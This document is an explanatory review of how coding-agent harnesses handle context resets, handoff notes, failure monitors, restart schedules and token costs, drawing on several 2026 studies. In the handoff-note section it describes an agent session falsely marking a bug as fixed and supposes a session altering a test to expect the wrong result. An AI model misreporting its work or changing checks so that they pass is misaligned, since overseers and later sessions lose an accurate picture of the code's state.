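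They also tried giving the evaluator the generator's reasoning, but preferred a structured handoff. Prabaker and Wilson warn that an evaluator that sees this reasoning can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence. This fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models rated patches more accurately in a new session.

In a comparison on the game-making application, the three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. Resets can't explain this cost, because the system no longer used them. It built far more than the single agent (the plan listed 16 features) and ran repeated tests. Its game also responded to the keyboard, unlike the single agent's. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because it covered only one application and the systems differed in several ways.

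A continuous session can also abandon an old approach. After each evaluation of a web design, Anthropic told the generator either to refine the current version or to try something different. On the tenth round of a museum website, it replaced a polished page with a three-dimensional gallery. But the engineer often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one, which is a good reason to save checkpoints even when nothing is broken.

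### The "Ralph Wiggum" loop

A much simpler harness became popular among programmers in late 2025. Geoffrey Huntley had introduced it that July and named it after a character in *The Simpsons*. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley gives its purest form, a single line of shell script:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Huntley's design sends the same prompt to a new session each time the previous one ends. The prompt directs the agent to a folder of specifications and a plan called `fix_plan.md`. The agent chooses the most important item, writes the code, runs the relevant tests, then updates the plan and saves its work. Huntley recommends one item per session because results get worse as the context fills up.

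Huntley used the loop to build a programming language, and describes several errors that carried over from one session to the next. The worst was in the specification of the lexer, the part of a compiler that divides source code into words and symbols. The specification defined one keyword twice, for two conflicting purposes. Huntley noticed only after a month, and until then the model read the same contradiction at the start of every new session.

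The plan was easier to repair. The planning prompt includes a warning that `fix_plan.md` "may be incorrect" and an instruction to compare the existing code with the specifications. Huntley also often deletes the plan and has the agent write a new one. This partial restart keeps the code and specifications but removes any false claims that had built up in the plan.

New sessions also made mistakes because they had too little information. An agent would search for a function, miss it, conclude that it didn't exist and write it again. Huntley added an instruction not to assume that a feature is missing. Agents must also write down why each test matters, because a later session won't have the original reasoning and may have to decide whether to delete the test.

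*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes a failure that began even earlier. Dex wrote half a page about a productivity application, then had one loop turn it into specifications and another build from them, without reading the specifications or the code. The result was poor, and the specifications turned out to be far from what Dex wanted.

Anthropic later released *Ralph Loop*, a plugin based on the technique, but it intercepts the agent's attempt to stop and sends the prompt again in the same conversation. The conversation is compacted when necessary, and the old transcript can still influence the next attempt. Dex objects that this misses the purpose of the technique, which is to give each small piece of work its own context. Apache's *spec-loop* keeps the fresh contexts and puts each item in a separate proposed change, so a person can reject one item without undoing the others.

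### Checking a handoff note against the files

Suppose a session working on `stats.py` finishes with this note:

```text
DONE  median: returns the middle value
DONE  last_n_mean: short lists fixed
NEXT  write mode
```

The second line is false. The file still contains the wrong divisor:

```python
def last_n_mean(values, n):
    recent = values[max(0, len(values) - n):]
    return sum(recent) / n
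```

A new session that relies on the note will move on to `mode` and leave the bug unfixed. In Anthropic's cycle, a feature wrongly marked as passing has the same effect, because later sessions choose only from features that don't pass. The quick test at the start of a session would also miss the bug if it didn't include a short list.

To catch the false line, the harness can store a check with each claim and run it before the new session starts:

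| Claim in the note | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `median` returns the middle value | `median([3, 1, 2])` should return 2 | Returns 2, so the claim stays |
| `last_n_mean` handles short lists | `last_n_mean([4, 8], 3)` should return 6 | Returns 4, so the task reopens |
| `mode` is still missing | Search the project for a function that does this | Finds none, so the task stays on the list |

The harness would then replace the false line with the test result:

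```text
TODO  last_n_mean: [4, 8] with n = 3 returns 4, should return 6
```

The new line leaves out the old session's theory about the slice, so the next session can look for the cause without it. Storing a hash of `stats.py` with each result, as Gao and colleagues propose, would also show whether a result still applies to the current file.

The expected values have to come from the original task. If the old session had changed the test to expect 4, the check would confirm the false claim. The last row of the table is less certain than the others, because a search can miss a function with an unexpected name. The new session can't check a claim such as "the user wants an error for empty lists" against the files, so it has to compare the claim with the user's request or ask the user.

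### Stopping a run that is likely to fail

Wang and colleagues use no written notes. They argue that long text summaries of a stopped run anchor the next attempt to the same faulty reasoning. They cite other research on anchoring in language models but don't report results for restarts with a summary, so their experiment can't show how much worse a summary would have been.

The system has two parts. The first, Fail-Fast, monitors an agent and stops it when failure looks likely. Fail-Fast is a small language model based on Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the bug report, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code.

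To train it, the researchers recorded 11 attempts at each of 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, and set aside 100 of them for testing. An attempt can take up to 100 steps, but its final result gives only one label. To get more labels, the researchers replayed the agent's commands and ran the official tests on its unfinished code. If four tests must change from failing to passing and one of them passes after a given step, progress at that step is 25%.

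At each step, the monitor combines three numbers:

*p*(fail) = σ(*w*₁*v* + *w*₂*g* + *w*₃*φ* + *b*)

Here *v* is the monitor's estimate that the run will succeed, *g* is its estimate of progress on the tests, and *φ* is the share of the 100 steps already used. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned in training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor has no access to the official test results during a live run. It starts evaluating the run after 20 steps and stops the agent once enough steps have had a high predicted chance of failure.

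Stopping more runs catches more failures but also interrupts more that would have succeeded. The researchers therefore set a target false-positive rate, the share of runs that would have succeeded that the monitor may stop. With a target of 25% and Qwen3.6 27B as the agent, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 test runs. Of these, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

### Offering the old edits to a new session

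The second part, Restart-Smart, recovers the stopped agent's edits. The software replays the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the project and records the changed lines after each edit. Because the agent might be halfway through a repair when the alarm sounds, the software includes the next edit after the alarm and continues until five steps have passed without another edit.

A new session then starts with the original bug report and the original code. It doesn't include the old conversation, but the model has a tool to inspect, apply or remove the old edits. None of the edits are applied at the start. The prompt describes them as possibly correct, incomplete or wrong, and tells the model to reproduce the bug before applying them.

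In the `stats.py` example, the new session would see that the old one had replaced `values[-n:]` with a longer expression. It could run the failing test, apply the edit, find that the function still returns 4 and remove the edit. The old explanation would be gone, but the edit would still draw attention to the slice. A wrong edit is a kind of wrong draft, so this method may reduce contextual drag without removing it.

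### Results compared with a cold restart

Wang and colleagues compared this method with a cold restart after the same alarms. These are the results for Qwen3.6 27B, with run counts calculated from the paper's percentages:

| Result | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued, out of 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost, out of 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain in successful runs | 1 | 26 |
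| Success rate (66.6% with no monitor) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The cold restart rescued 23 runs and ruined 22, a net gain of one. Keeping the edits saved 25 more runs than the cold restart, including 15 that the monitor should not have stopped. The old edits therefore helped mainly by limiting the damage from false alarms, and less by helping the model recover from real failures.

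Some of that protection came from letting the old agent finish its edit. When the software cut the run immediately, the restart lost 15 of the 80 wrongly stopped runs (18.8%), compared with 7 when the software waited. The extra steps also help explain the higher token use. Wang and colleagues didn't give the cold restart the same number of tokens, which it could have used for further attempts.

The other two models gained less:

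| Model | No monitor | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

The advantage over a cold restart was statistically significant for Qwen3.6 27B (p = 0.001) and for the three models together, but not for either of the other models alone. The 500 runs per model were five attempts at each of 100 bugs. The significance tests treated the runs as independent, but attempts at the same bug tend to have similar results, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

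The researchers also tried correcting the agent without restarting it, using an existing method called SWE-PRM, in which Claude Sonnet 4 comments on the run while it continues. This raised the 9B model's success rate by 4.2 points and lowered the 27B model's by 3.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Advice from a stronger model may help a weak agent and distract a better one, but this test is too small to establish that.

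### What each design loses and passes on

| Design | What the next session gets | What it can lose | Errors it can inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous session with compaction | A summary, recent messages and all files | Details of older messages | Errors in the files, the summary and the recent messages |
| Anthropic's session cycle | Code, feature list and handoff note | Warnings and reasons that nobody wrote down | Bugs, false notes, wrong completion marks and design mistakes in the list |
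| Ralph loop | Code, specifications and plan | Anything missing from the files | Bugs, contradictory specifications and an outdated plan |
| Restart-Smart | Original code and the option to apply old edits | New files, test results and knowledge of failed approaches | Wrong edits, including comments in the code |

Restart-Smart suits a single bug because the original report defines the whole task and a new session can reasonably start again from the original code. It drops every file that the old agent created, which would be a serious loss in a project built from scratch. If an agent put its repair in a new module and changed an old file to use it, the new session would receive the changed file without the module.

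Anthropic's cycle suits a long project because each session can build on many finished features. But those features become the baseline for later sessions, even if they contain bugs. In Restart-Smart, a new session can choose whether to use old work, while in the other designs the project already contains it. A new session in Anthropic's cycle could do the same with the latest feature by starting from the previous checkpoint and applying the newest edits only after testing them.

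The handoff note also records what didn't work, which edits can't show. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated log of each attempted fix, the bug it was meant to solve and the result. This log could keep a new session from repeating a failed fix, but it could also bring back the anchoring that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid, especially if it includes the old agent's guess about the bug's cause.

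### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's published accounts of its 2026 models support longer sessions. In *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition says that Claude Fable 5, left to work overnight, made real progress for eight hours, whereas earlier models drifted after anything from a few minutes to an hour. Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5 describes runs of several days in which the model continues to follow its instructions, and advises developers to reconsider which parts of their harnesses they still need.

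Anthropic did this with its own coding agent. In July 2026, it reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session.

These reports come from the company that sells the models, and none compares resets with compaction on the same tasks. They cover models available in July, and several newer ones have appeared since. A model that can work for eight hours may need fewer resets to keep going, but the length of a run doesn't show how often the model carries an early mistake forward.

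Fresh contexts can still be useful in these systems. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 2.8% higher on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, when it could hand parts of the work to subagents, each with its own context. When asked whether to use new sessions or one continuous session, Prabaker and Wilson declined to give a fixed limit on context length and recommended testing both on the task. Even in their continuous sessions with Opus 4.6, they kept the plan and work records in files, because repeated compaction can gradually distort the information in the model's context about its earlier work.

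## Deciding when a restart is worth its cost

An agent that looks likely to fail doesn't necessarily need a restart, because a new run might be even less likely to succeed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write *V* for the chance of success if the agent continues, and *R* for the chance that a new run succeeds with the budget that is left. A restart raises the chance of success when

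*R* > *V*

Suppose an agent has used 60 of its 100 steps. A new run would succeed 70% of the time with 100 steps, but only 20% of the time with the remaining 40. If the current run still has a 25% chance of succeeding, the agent should continue, even though it will probably fail.

This is why an accurate failure monitor can make an agent worse, as Jain and Vedam (2026) show in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of one task, half of which would succeed, and a monitor that is right 90% of the time stops 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If a new run succeeds with probability *p*, restarting rescues 45*p* runs and loses 5(1 − *p*), for a net gain of 50*p* − 5. The agent therefore loses 5 successful runs when *p* is zero and gains 35 when *p* is 0.8.

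The rule also explains why cold restarts gained almost nothing in the study by Wang and colleagues. The new runs succeeded 42% of the time, but 41% of the stopped runs would have succeeded anyway, so *R* and *V* were almost equal.

### Capping every run

Software can also restart without a monitor by giving every attempt the same limit of *c* steps and starting a new attempt whenever one reaches it. Let *T* be the number of steps an attempt needs to succeed. Assume that attempts are independent and that a reliable check detects success.

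Each attempt uses min(*T*, *c*) steps. If it fails, the software is back where it started and faces the same expected cost again:

expected cost = E[min(*T*, *c*)] + (1 − P(*T* ≤ *c*)) × expected cost

Solving for the expected cost gives:

expected cost = E[min(*T*, *c*)] / P(*T* ≤ *c*)

Suppose half of all runs finish at step 10 and half at step 200. With no cap, the average is 105 steps. With a cap of 10 steps, after which the agent restarts, each attempt takes 10 steps and half succeed, so the agent needs 10 / 0.5 = 20 steps on average. But if every run needs 50 steps, an agent with the same cap never finishes.

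| Cap | Half finish at step 10, half at step 200 | All finish at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| 10 steps | 20 steps | Never succeeds |
| 100 steps | 110 steps | 50 steps |
| None | 105 steps | 50 steps |

A cap of 100 is slightly worse than no cap in the first case because it stops slow runs halfway and wastes the work already done.

Setup time also weakens the case for a cap. If every attempt starts with 40 steps of reading the project, the uncapped total rises to 145 steps. With a cap of 10 steps after setup, the total is (40 + 10) / 0.5 = 100, so the cap saves 45 steps instead of 85. It saves nothing when setup takes 85 steps.

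Restarts help when a run that hasn't finished early is unlikely to finish soon. If runs become more likely to finish as they go on, restarting throws away a run that was probably close to finishing. The formula also depends heavily on the accuracy of the test, because a test that accepts a wrong program ends the search with a false success.

### The Luby sequence

In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman addressed the case in which nobody knows how long successful runs take. A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a right answer when it finishes, but takes a random amount of time. They proposed attempts with these lengths, in any chosen unit:

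1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds a number twice the previous maximum. The first 15 attempts include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length therefore gets eight units of time in total, so no single guess at the right length takes up most of the time.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that the sequence's expected time exceeds that of the best fixed cap by at most a roughly logarithmic factor. With a unit of 10 steps, the sequence takes about 22 steps on average in the first example above, close to the best possible 20. When every run needs 50 steps, the first 14 attempts are too short and use 240 steps together. The 15th succeeds after another 50, for a total of 290.

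The guarantee holds only if the software can keep restarting for as long as it takes. An agent limited to 100 steps would use them up before reaching that attempt.

### Fixed, geometric and Luby schedules on coding agents

Jain and Vedam compared these schedules in one of three October 2026 studies of restarts. They used real bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and a simple coding agent called mini-swe-agent. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each made five attempts at seven bugs, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. A separate program ran the official tests after every action to record when the code first passed.

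The researchers then used the recorded finishing times to calculate how each schedule would have performed with 30 calls in total. In a geometric schedule, each cap is a fixed multiple of the previous one.

| Schedule | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of up to 30 calls | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| Restart after 16 calls | 85.1% | 26.3% |
| Best geometric schedule | 84.6% | 22.9% |
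| Luby schedules | 45.7% to 67.4% | 0% |

The 16-call cap was among the best for Luna, which usually finished early. DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls, so the same cap lowered its score by 42 percentage points. Every attempt the Luby schedules allowed DeepSeek was shorter than its shortest recorded success.

Luna's small gain also came from a single failed run. On one bug, four attempts had succeeded within nine calls and the fifth was still running at call 16. Restarting that attempt had an estimated 80% chance of success, which raised the average over seven bugs by 1/7 × 1/5 × 0.8, or 2.3 percentage points. When the researchers chose the cap for each bug using only the other six bugs, Luna's score fell to 75.5%, below its score with no restart.

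They then tested the 16-call cap on 12 new SymPy bugs. Luna solved seven of them in every attempt by call 15, so the cap made no difference there. On the five harder ones, Luna succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, at call 23, and the cap would have stopped that run. Over all 19 bugs, restarting scored 68.2% and continuing 68.4%.

Five attempts per bug are far too few to set a separate rule for each bug. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for *R* and *V* at six decision points on every bug. In all 103 cases where at least one run was still going, the intervals overlapped, so they couldn't tell which choice was better.

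### Choosing the right tasks or the weaker attempts

A monitor can predict failure because a task is hard or because a particular attempt is going badly. Only the second is a reason to restart the task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on real software issues, covering four combinations of an open model and a harness.

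The main decision point came after 20,000 tokens. By then, 88% of the runs still active in the largest collection had executed a test and 33% had edited code. The researchers measured how often a predictor scored a successful run higher than a failed one, counting ties as half, so guessing would average 0.5.

Across all tasks, a simple predictor scored 0.57 using the issue description alone and 0.61 with counts of the agent's actions added. When comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, it did no better than chance. A small language model adapted from Wang and colleagues' monitor and tested on 32,406 attempts also did no better than chance in this comparison.

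A predictor that used only each task's usual success rate scored 0.97 across tasks and 0.50 within them. A monitor can therefore score very well on an ordinary test and still be unable to tell which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

Such a monitor can still beat random restarts. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one. Continuing succeeds 90% of the time on the easy task and 10% on the hard one. A restart has less budget left, so it succeeds 70% and 5% of the time. On average, 100 attempts succeed if all of them continue, 87.5 if a random half are restarted, and 95 if all the hard ones are restarted. Restarting the hard ones beats restarting at random because a restart lowers the success rate less on the hard task, not because the monitor identifies weak attempts. Both policies do worse than never restarting.

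Srinivasan and colleagues found this pattern by combining recorded runs under a total limit of 75,000 tokens. If a policy stopped a run at 20,000 tokens, they replaced it with another recorded run of the same task that had 55,000 tokens to finish. The monitor's policy restarted the lower-scoring half of the runs, and the random policy restarted the same number. The random policy's scores below follow from the differences the paper reports.

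| Agent | Continue | Restart by score | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands with Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

For SWE-agent, restarting by score had an advantage of 1.98 percentage points over restarting at random. Choosing which tasks to restart accounted for 1.75 points, and choosing which attempts to restart accounted for 0.24. Continuing without a restart solved 8 percentage points more than restarting by score and used slightly fewer tokens, averaging 68,100 compared with 69,930.

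Continuing was better in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, token limit and restart policy, and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting raised success by 0.003 percentage points and used 376 more tokens. Restarts had little chance in many of these comparisons, because the lowest limits left a replacement only 10,000 or 30,000 tokens and at least 91% of runs needed more. The limits of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens are fairer to restarts, but continuing was still better in 111 of the 112 comparisons at those limits.

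Evidence about individual attempts improved too late to be of much use. In the largest collection, the score for runs of the same task rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, by which point only 23% of the runs were still going.

These results concern cold restarts and fairly weak monitors. The language model monitor read at most 4,096 tokens of each run and, unlike the original monitor, hadn't learned from test results on unfinished code. Restarts that offer the new session the old edits, as in the design by Wang and colleagues, might also do better.

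### What late detection costs

Shen and colleagues measured *V* directly by returning an agent to points along its failed runs and letting it continue many times. The agent, mini-swe-agent with Qwen3.6 27B and a limit of 100 steps, tried to fix each of 150 real bugs eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 bugs and never on 28. A restart helps little with either group, because a new run will usually end the same way.

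The researchers therefore studied 47 failed runs on bugs that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They rebuilt the files as they stood at chosen steps, gave the agent its original history and let it continue for its remaining steps. They ran 15,576 continuations, about 331 per failed run. To estimate *R*, they counted how many of the eight original attempts had succeeded within the number of steps left.

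Restarting every run at a fixed step shows the cost of waiting:

| Restart after | Chance of rescuing a failed run |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 37% |
| 20 steps | 34% |
| 30 steps | 27% |
| 50 steps | 2% |

Runs took 61 steps on average, so a replacement that started at step 50 rarely had time to finish. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered overall success on these bugs from 44% to 37%, because it also stopped runs that would have succeeded.

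The paper defines the restart point as the earliest step at which *R* exceeds *V* by at least 10 percentage points. Thirty of the 47 failed runs had a restart point, at step 7 on average. Restarting those runs at that point would have raised overall success to 57%. Waiting until the estimates showed that *V* was almost certainly below 15% would have given 53%. Both figures assume that the monitor never restarts a run that would have succeeded, which no real monitor can ensure.

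Shen and colleagues then tested the restarts with eight new runs for each of the 30 restart points. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But 13 of the restart points were at step zero, where continuing and restarting are the same, so any apparent gain there came from chance differences between the estimates. In those 13 cases, the new runs succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing.

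The gain came entirely from the other 17 cases, where new runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. In one scikit-learn bug, the chance of success had fallen to zero by step 19, and seven of eight new runs solved it. Choosing points with low estimates of *V* probably exaggerates the gain somewhat.

A monitor would have difficulty finding such points by reading the transcript. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in *V* came at or before the first edit, often when the agent adopted a wrong idea while reading code. For one matplotlib bug, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded before a file search led the agent to the wrong class, and none succeeded afterward.

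Four OpenAI models read the transcripts and marked the step where they thought the first mistake occurred. In 66% of cases, the chance of success didn't fall at that step. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Restarting wherever a model reported a mistake would have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

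### Counting the tokens

The studies above count model calls, steps or tokens in the transcript. The bill depends on how often the model reads each token. Suppose the software runs six rounds with a 2,000-token task, and the model writes a 3,000-token draft in each. If every earlier draft stays in the context, the input grows from 2,000 tokens in round one to 17,000 in round six:

- all drafts kept: 6 × 2,000 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) × 3,000 = 57,000
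- latest draft kept: 6 × 2,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 27,000
- cold restarts: 6 × 2,000 = 12,000

Feedback and other instructions would add to these totals. The number of drafts to reread grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so keeping everything for 12 rounds would take 222,000 input tokens.

Caching reduces the price of this repetition. The provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges much less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $5 for text that it stores for five minutes and $0.20 for text that it reads from the cache. If the rounds follow one another quickly and the provider caches prompts this short, the input costs are:

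| What each round includes | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and all earlier drafts | 57,000 | $0.23 | $0.09 |
| The task and the latest draft | 27,000 | $0.11 | $0.07 |
| The task only | 12,000 | $0.05 | $0.01 |

Writing the six drafts costs another $0.36 in every case, since output tokens cost $20 per million. Saving input tokens is therefore a weak reason to restart on short tasks like this one.

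On large projects, a restart can instead cost more than continuing. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 tokens of code in its context. With Opus 5.5, rereading that code from the cache in a continuing session costs $0.02, while storing it again in a new session costs $0.50. For GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding costs are $0.10 and $1.25 at the November 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $0.20 per million tokens for cached input and $8 for ordinary input, so the same code costs $0.02 if cached and $0.80 if not.

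A restart can still recover this cost if the old transcript is long. Suppose the current Opus 5.5 session has 300,000 tokens in its context and a new one would need only the 100,000 tokens of code. The first call after the restart costs $0.50 instead of $0.06. Every later call saves $0.04 because the model reads 200,000 fewer cached tokens. The restart therefore pays for itself after 11 more calls. An agent that has to search for the right files again will take longer to break even.

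If a pause is long enough for the cache to expire, restarting is cheaper immediately, because continuing means storing all 300,000 tokens again for $1.50, compared with $0.50 for the new session. Software can also make restarts cheaper by placing the same code at the beginning of every prompt, so a new session can use the old cache until it expires.

### Lost progress and repeated mistakes

A failed attempt may contain useful work. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning, continuing from a model's partial reasoning beat a fresh start in all nine comparisons where both had the same total number of tokens. But a fresh start with 8,192 tokens reached the required success rate in 11 of 13 cases, so the old reasoning mostly saved tokens and rarely made an otherwise impossible problem solvable.

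Returning to an earlier point can save some of that work. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes failed attempts by Qwen3 4B at problems from the 2026 AIME maths contest. The researchers cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 continuations from each point. In the examples shown, the success rate was high for continuations from early points, then fell sharply and stayed low for later ones. Restarting just before the drop would keep the useful reasoning, but software would first have to find that point, which the results from Shen and colleagues suggest is difficult.

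A cold restart also discards information about what failed. If a model takes the same wrong approach in 80% of new runs, there is a 51% chance that three restarts will all take it.

Jain and Vedam started an agent from the original code on four difficult bugs and gave it every failed patch for each bug, labeled as failed. None of the four runs succeeded within 12 calls, though one patch passed 99 of 100 relevant tests. Earlier runs without the failed patches hadn't solved these bugs within 12 calls either, so the experiment can't show whether providing them helped or hurt.

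### Delay and effects outside the session

Restarts also take time. In another experiment on the same four bugs, Jain and Vedam cleared an agent's conversation after three invalid tool requests in a row, but kept its files. The agent without resets stopped at that point, while the one with resets continued until it had used its 60 calls. Average time rose from 310 to 513 seconds and average cost from 3.8 to 5.9 cents.

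The reset agent succeeded in none of its 20 attempts and the ordinary agent succeeded in one. The reset kept invalid requests from ending an attempt, but it left any wrong edits in the files. With so few attempts, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit on other bugs.

Running several attempts in parallel avoids most of the delay. However, it uses compute on attempts that may not be needed, and each attempt requires its own copy of the files.

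Starting a new session or restoring a copy of the files cannot undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, paying a bill or changing a customer's record. A new session that knows only the original task may repeat them. The three October studies offer no evidence about this risk because they used recorded runs or agents without network access.

Software can reduce the risk of repeating outside actions after a restart by logging them separately from the transcript and checking the real state before a new session acts. It can also attach the same identification number to every retry of a payment, so that a payment service that supports such numbers charges the customer only once. A sent email can't be undone the way a new file can be deleted, so the new session needs a record that the old one sent it.

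These costs belong in the decision as well. If a successful run is worth a fixed amount of money, a restart is worthwhile when

(*R* − *V*) × value of success > expected extra cost of restarting

Suppose success is worth $20. If a restart costs an extra $0.44 in tokens, *R* must exceed *V* by 2.2 percentage points to justify it. If the restart also has a 5% chance of paying a $200 bill twice, its expected cost rises by $10, and *R* must exceed *V* by about 52 points.
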